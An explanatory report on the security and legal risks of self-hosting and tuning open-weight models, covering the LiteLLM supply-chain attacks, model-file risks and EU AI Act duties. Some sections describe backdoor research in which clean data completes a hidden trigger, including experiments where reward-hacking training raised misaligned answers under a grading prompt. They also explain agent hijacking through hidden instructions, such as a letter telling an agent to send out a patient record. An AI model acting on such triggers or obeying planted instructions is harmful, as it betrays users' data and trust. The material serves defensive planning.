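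Some visitors clearly meant harm, though. They tried to read cloud passwords and private keys from the server, or to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to create altered models under the names of official ones, or models instructed to ask users for Bitcoin. The decoys couldn't run any of this, so the study shows what attackers attempt but not how often they succeed on a real server.

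Elzer and colleagues found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers listed on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who counted 152,137 over 362 days. The Shodan figure is a better guide to how many are exposed at one time, because the larger count is cumulative and includes servers that were online only briefly. Neither figure covers other programs, such as vLLM, or shows how many of the servers belong to institutions.

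The hospital's model server doesn't need a public address. Only the gateway should be able to reach it, using a password, and ordinary users shouldn't be able to add or replace models. The hospital should also block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need, to make it harder for an intruder to send out stolen data. Regular scans from outside the building would show whether someone has exposed the server by mistake.

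### A gateway full of keys

An institution that uses several outside providers needs an access key for each. A gateway lets it store the keys in one place instead of copying them into every department's software. This makes the keys easier to replace, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway can take all of them and run models at the institution's expense.

In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway program that Nebula uses in Amsterdam. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work for LiteLLM, explain how the October attack happened.

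| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM's staff accidentally publish the master key to an internal tool, then remove it from view but don't cancel it |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and finds a login token with full control of LiteLLM's code |
| After 10 October | The attacker steals more tokens, looking mainly for keys to AI providers |
| 21 October, 11:40 | The attacker publishes version 1.107.0 through LiteLLM's own release system |
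| 21 October, about 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff notice |
| 21 October, 13:23 | Downloads stop on PyPI, the main website for Python software |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the ready-to-run copies on other sites |

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule that week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could use one engineer's stolen token to request the release and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang say the attacker had enough control to remove the rule even if the company hadn't relaxed it.

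The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, not only LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the gateway's database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. The number of victims is unknown because one company's automated systems may download a program many times. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

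Checking the program's digital signature would not have helped, because a signature only shows where a file came from, and LiteLLM's own system had signed this one.

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, adding isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). These changes didn't prevent the October attack, which started with a key that staff had forgotten to cancel. LiteLLM then began cancelling all its tokens, and it replaced its signing key on 23 October. In November it began signing releases without a stored key that someone could steal (LiteLLM).

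Users can protect themselves more simply by specifying the exact version of each program to install and waiting about three days before installing a new one, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends. The report says people downloaded the malicious March versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, and estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. Either precaution would probably have protected the hospital in both attacks, because the malicious versions were gone within three hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period.

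The hospital should also set a spending limit on each key. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to send 1,000 agent requests an hour, each with 86,200 tokens, to a model that costs $10 per million tokens. The hospital would owe $862 an hour. A monthly limit of $300 would stop the thief after about 21 minutes, but only if the hospital sets it with the provider. Someone who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway and any limit set there.

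Access keys can also leak through logs. In March, LiteLLM found that one type of filter could make the gateway log them in plain text, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

### Is the model file what it seems to be?

Some older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. The hospital should prefer the newer safetensors format, which stores only the weights and a description of them. Some models also come with their own Python code, which staff should read before they allow it to run.

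Anyone can upload an altered model under a name that resembles a well-known developer's. The hospital should download from the developer's verified account and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. If even one weight has changed, the checksums won't match. This comparison can't verify a quantized copy made by a stranger, because quantization also changes the file. The hospital can quantize the original itself or use a quantized copy from the developer.

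A correct checksum doesn't show that the developer's own model is harmless. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified several times by different people, any of whom could add a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular word or situation. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If the trigger appears in one letter in 10,000, a test of 300 letters has a 3% chance of including it.

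### How clean data can complete a backdoor

An institution can also introduce a backdoor itself by training a model on someone else's data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that checking such data on its own can give false reassurance.

In one experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up habits from another copy of itself even through unrelated text. A second copy trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users by a copy with no instruction about German. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

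Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the 5,000 poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to the task and ignore the name. The clean examples contain the same task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the only difference. They express this as a formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the habit that the model shows when the trigger appears, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they differ only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. With 100,000 clean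 examples and q = 1, it rises to 76%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with their experiment doesn't prove the explanation.

A second experiment involved bad behaviour instead of German. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks, with a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading. When the model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7% of its responses to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned, the rate reached 15.7%. With a normal system prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

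Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and an image classifier, using poisoned data they made themselves. Their results show that such a backdoor is possible, not that anyone has put one in a published model. But most of the experiments used small models trained with LoRA, the kind a hospital is likely to train.

Suppose the hospital buys 5,000 example summaries from a supplier whose letters all have the same header. It trains a test model on them, finds nothing wrong and mixes them with its own data. The header could then act as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks before mixing data from different sources, although they haven't tested this. The hospital should also test the final model on letters with and without the header.

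### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US government's CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to a commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher measures against Chinese developers. One weakness, agent hijacking, matters especially to institutions that use agents. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website (CAISI). For example, a referral letter could contain a sentence telling a hospital's agent to send a patient's record to an outside address.

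In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading US models. In a later CAISI assessment, GLM-5.2 appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models the agency had tested, though that doesn't mean it is as robust as US models. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI measured how well the model can attack other software, so it is little help in deciding whether the model is safe to run.

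Poor training could explain the weaknesses measured in these hijacking tests, but a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder is harder to interpret. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request said it was for a US defence contractor. If that increase is relative, and 100 of 1,000 programs would otherwise have been vulnerable, the number would rise to 119. The test can't show whether someone trained the model to do this or it picked up an association from its training data. A software team can repeat the test with its own organisation's name, but should review the code for flaws whatever the result.

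On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Clarke and colleagues' experiments support the general point, but the warning applies to any model whose training an outsider can't inspect, including American ones, and it isn't evidence of a backdoor in a particular model. The committee also found that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, which is a good reason for an institution to keep a list of every model it runs.

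### Where the letters go

A Chinese model and a Chinese host create different risks. If the hospital uses DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek receives its letters, but not if the hospital runs the downloaded weights itself. Weights can't open an internet connection, but the software around them can. An agent that can send email or open websites could also leak a letter if someone hijacked it.

Running the model locally doesn't remove its weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's service. The hijacking results therefore apply to a copy on the hospital's server or at an American host. They don't show how DeepSeek handles the data customers send it.

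### Is a hosted service safer?

A large provider can afford security staff who work around the clock, but few hospitals can do the same for one model server. The October attack on LiteLLM began before five in the morning in California. The last malicious copies stayed online for almost an hour after those on PyPI were taken down, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. A hospital with one trained employee would have to wake that person whenever an attack came at night.

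However, a provider that stores many customers' data is a more valuable target. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% chance a year of a break-in on their own model servers, while a shared host has a 0.5% chance. About 20 of the self-hosting hospitals would have a break-in each year. With the host, an average of only five hospitals a year would be affected, but a single break-in could expose all 1,000 at once. Each hospital would be safer with the host, but a health ministry might still prefer self-hosting to avoid the risk of a breach that exposes every hospital's data.

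A hospital can reduce its risk by deleting each letter from the model server after summarising it. If it uses only local models, it also has no provider keys that could be stolen. But it still depends on outside software. If nobody has time to install security updates or check for break-ins, the letters are probably safer with a good host.

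## Who is legally responsible for a modified or self-hosted model?

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on this question. Its AI Act attaches duties to roles, and one institution can have several roles at once. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definitions, which in simpler words are:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. It is still a provider if it charges nothing.
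- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
- A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can become part of many different systems.

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is a model, and a tool that a hospital builds around it is a system. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an institution can be the provider of a system that it never sells or shares.

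Suppose a public hospital in the EU wants to rank applicants for nursing jobs. It downloads Qwen3-8B, trains it on 20,000 past applications that recruiters have graded, and runs the result on its own server. Alibaba is the provider of the original model. The hospital is the deployer of the ranking tool and, because it built the tool, also its provider.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to do five things:

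1. keep technical documentation for the authorities;
2. give documentation to companies and institutions that build systems on the model;
3. appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere;
4. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
5. publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first three obligations. For this exemption, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information about how to use the model. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

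The exemption doesn't help the hospital. If Alibaba qualifies, it doesn't have to prepare the second kind of documentation for the hospital or have a representative in the EU whom the hospital could contact. The hospital would have to rely on what Alibaba publishes, which must at least cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a system.

A developer loses the exemption if its model has "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to change the classification.

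Many of the largest open-weight models are probably above this limit. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 30 trillion tokens. The guidelines' examples include much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter public model in the earlier cost estimate would stay below the limit, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

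### Do revenue-limited licences qualify?

The guidelines don't mention revenue limits, but they rule out several similar conditions. A licence doesn't qualify if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A model also doesn't qualify if its developer charges for "use over a certain scale". Revenue is another measure of scale, so a licence that requires a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue very probably doesn't qualify.

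The table applies the guidelines to some of the licences compared earlier. The answers in the last column are interpretations, since no court has ruled on them.

| Condition in the licence | Example | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the licence notice | gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| Follow an acceptable-use policy | Muse Spark Open | Only if the restrictions are proportionate and protect safety or fundamental rights |
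| Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue | Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, Muse Spark Open | Very probably not |
| Security review above $10 billion | GLM-5.3 | Unclear |

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. The guidelines allow reasonable safety checks on users if the criteria are objective and don't discriminate unfairly. Z.ai could argue that its security review qualifies, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its use of the model would be.

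Chae and colleagues found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, so most popular models probably meet the licence condition. An institution can still use a model that doesn't, and may even be better off, because the developer must then supply documentation that it could otherwise withhold.

### When does tuning create a new provider?

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

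For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the guidelines use the same estimate, with P parameters and D training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Counting only the active parameters makes sense for a mixture-of-experts model, because the guidelines' general method is to count the operations actually performed.

Suppose a company fine-tunes Ergo on one billion tokens:

6 × 55 billion × 1 billion = 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations

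If the company doesn't know how much computation Amazon used and can't estimate it, the guidelines supply fixed thresholds instead.

| Original model | Threshold | Compared with the company's run |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² | About 100 times as much |
| Model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 10,000 times as much |

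Even if a regulator counted all 1.1 trillion of Ergo's parameters, the run would reach only a fifth of the lower threshold. If the regulator counted only active parameters, the company would need about 100 billion tokens to reach it. That is 34 million of the hospital's 3,000-token letters, or about 140 years' worth at 20,000 a month.

When the original computation is known, the test only requires comparing token counts, because the tuned model has essentially the same number of parameters as the original and P cancels out. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion tokens, so the hospital would have to train it on more than 12 trillion to become its provider. If each of the 20,000 applications is 2,000 tokens long and the hospital trains on them three times, it uses 120 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

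Continued pretraining or reinforcement learning on the scale of Cursor's could come much closer. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk must also count the computation it uses to generate private training data, including examples it throws away. It doesn't have to count the computation used to train a teacher model for distillation.

A company that passes the modification threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the duties for such models. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't necessarily avoid these duties, because under the guidelines a model counts as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights.

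An institution can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, whoever builds the model into a system in the EU counts as its provider. The hospital should check for such an exclusion before it downloads a model.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on small amounts of harmless data badly weakened some models' refusals, though it would use too little computation to meet the one-third test. The guidelines call the test "indicative", and Technology's Legal Edge notes that regulators are to judge significant changes case by case, so someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a powerful model can't be sure of escaping a provider's duties. People doing ordinary tuning have less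 reason to worry, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the hiring tool becomes high-risk

The hospital isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, but it still has a provider's duties for the ranking tool, regardless of how much computation it used. The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Choosing among job applicants is on that list.

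The hospital would face the same duties if it did no training and repurposed a system someone else had built. Suppose it buys a chat assistant for general office work, and the personnel department writes a page of instructions that make it score applications. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which someone other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

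- putting its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system;
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The chat assistant falls under the third. Its original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must give the hospital technical documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignores such a statement has to prove, without the original provider's help, that the assistant is safe.

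The legal position is less clear if one recruiter pastes a few applications into the assistant without telling anyone. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that changes of purpose are especially hard to judge for general-purpose systems, which have no single fixed purpose. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how suppliers and users share responsibility, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until those guidelines appear, the hospital should forbid such use or treat it as high-risk.

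If the hospital bought a finished hiring product, the seller would keep most of the provider's duties. The hospital might take over those duties if it then tuned the product on its own job applications and the tuning counted as a substantial change. A change is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. The hospital could therefore ask the seller to include customer tuning in that assessment and set limits on it.

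The Act generally exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, but not when someone uses them for high-risk purposes, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A university that builds a ranking model solely for research on bias is also outside the Act, but it would need to comply before using the same model to choose its own staff.

A medical tool can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. A program that only shortens letters for a doctor may not count as a medical device, but one that recommends a dose is much more likely to. The hospital should get a legal opinion on its letter summariser before adding any feature that gives advice.

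### What the hospital must do, and by when

The table covers the hiring tool from its preparation to the point where a fault occurs. It combines the duties in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act.

| Stage | As provider | As deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Set up quality management, write technical documentation, assess the tool against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool | Assess its effects on fundamental rights, and inform staff who will be subject to it and their representatives |
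| In daily use | Keep the documentation up to date and the logs under its control | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee the tool, make sure the input data suits its purpose, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is used |
| When something goes wrong | Correct the tool and inform the authorities | Stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents |

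The rights assessment applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary private employer could skip it for a hiring tool. The public hospital has to describe who might be harmed, how people will supervise the tool and how applicants can complain, then send the results to the national authority. The hospital can reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires.

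The duty to keep logs for six months may conflict with the hospital's wish to store as little personal data as possible. The Act lets data protection law set a different period, so the hospital's privacy officer has to decide how to reconcile the two. A "serious incident" includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that unlawfully rejected older nurses could cause one without injuring anyone.

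These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
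| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for certain AI systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |

The hospital has about a year to prepare its hiring tool. If it starts using the tool sooner, it should check the transitional rules for systems already in use, which are in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Other laws still apply during the postponement, so a discriminatory ranking could already break employment law.

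Since August, the hospital has had to make sure patients who use its assistant know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, points out that the transparency rules already apply despite the delay for high-risk systems.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test their models, require them to reduce risks and order a model's recall. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so the hospital would normally deal with one of them about its hiring tool. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

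A recall of Qwen wouldn't stop the hospital's own copy from running, and the guidelines don't specify what the hospital would then have to do. The hospital would at least have to reconsider its risk assessment, since it would know that the regulator had found the model dangerous.

A model's release date also affects what the hospital can expect from its developer. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B in spring 2025, so it has until August 2027 to meet its duties for that model. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the August 2025 cut-off and had to comply immediately. If a developer fails to meet its duties, anyone who builds a system on its model can complain to the AI Office. For a hospital, this is probably more realistic than suing a company in China.

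### American rules start with the user

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government see certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies its testing framework. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing people who spoke to American media, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the tests are to cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers submit these models voluntarily, although some people in the industry think releasing one without submitting it would be risky.

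The framework excludes American open-weight models, though the government may review them later if their abilities jump. The exclusion is strange because nobody can recall published weights, but it may make sense as a way to encourage open releases, or because American open models have lagged behind closed ones. A new American open-weight model may therefore reach an institution without any government test. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily check how it defines "most advanced".

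California's law on the most powerful models is also aimed at developers. Chae and colleagues give its threshold as 10²⁶ operations, about 300,000 times as many as in the company's tuning run on Ergo.

Other state and local laws apply directly to the institution that uses a model. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and has required them to tell people when they use it for hiring decisions. New York City requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. California requires hospitals to label AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The hospital's assistant for patients would need the label, but a summary that a doctor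 had checked would not. These duties apply whether the model is open or closed.

Older sector-specific rules also apply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that refuses someone a loan has to give specific reasons, and a low score from a model isn't specific enough. A bank that tunes its own model must therefore be able to explain its decisions. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, an American hospital needs a contract with any outside host that handles its patients' data. Self-hosting removes the need for that contract, but the hospital then has to protect the data itself. Federal rules also require hospitals that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support decisions about patient care.

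### When four parties share one model

So far the hospital has done nearly everything itself. Suppose instead that it pays a consultancy to tune Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a cloud company to host the result, which the hospital's recruiters use to rank applicants. If older nurses complain that the tool ranked them unfairly, each party can blame another. The bias might come from Alibaba's training data, from the recruiters' past grades, from the host's quantization, or from recruiters who followed the ranking without reading the applications.

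The AI Act doesn't determine who must compensate the nurses. The European Commission says its guidelines cover only the Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability. Staying below the one-third threshold is therefore no defence against a claim for damages.

With open weights, the hospital can at least look for the source of the fault. It can take a few hundred applications, make copies that differ only in the applicant's age, and run them all through the original Qwen with written instructions, the tuned model on its own machine, and the tuned model on the host's service. If the original gives both age groups the same average score but the tuned model scores older applicants 0.4 points lower on both machines, the likely cause is the tuning, not the host. That narrows the dispute from four parties to two, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the consultancy could reply that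 it trained the model on grades the hospital supplied. The hospital can run this test only if it has kept the original weights, the adapter and the training data.

Alibaba is the hardest party to hold responsible by contract. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply the model "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows. The Act seems to require more. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, setting out the information and help it will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, the hospital needs a written agreement with Alibaba, even though it may have downloaded the files without ever contacting the company. Perhaps a licence and good public documentation will be enough, but the European Commission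 page doesn't explain how this should work. The AI Office may publish free contract templates, which would help most if they covered downloaded weights.

Chae and colleagues point out that open-source licences rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights because no human wrote them. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of. A developer that can't enforce its usage policy has little power to stop harmful use, and a weaker case for blaming the user who broke the policy. The owners of texts in the training data could also make copyright claims, and a permissive licence from the developer doesn't protect the hospital against them.

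Product liability may help people who suffer physical harm. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. If a patient took a dangerous dose on the advice of the hospital's tuned assistant, the patient might therefore have claims against the hospital for both careless treatment and a defective product. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a free release by a large cloud company may still count as commercial. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not unfair rejection for a job, so the nurses would have to rely on discrimination law.

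In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue Workday for discrimination as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen candidates. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated. If other courts follow it, a consultancy that tunes a hiring model could be sued alongside the hospital that uses it.

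The hospital can still divide much of the risk in its contracts with the consultancy and the host. The consultancy could promise to test the tuned model for bias and hand over the training records, and the host could promise to run the exact version the hospital approved. Each contract should also state who pays if a claim results from that party's work. These contracts don't bind the nurses, who can still claim against the hospital, leaving it to recover the money from its suppliers. If the consultancy has gone bankrupt by then, the hospital will probably bear the loss.
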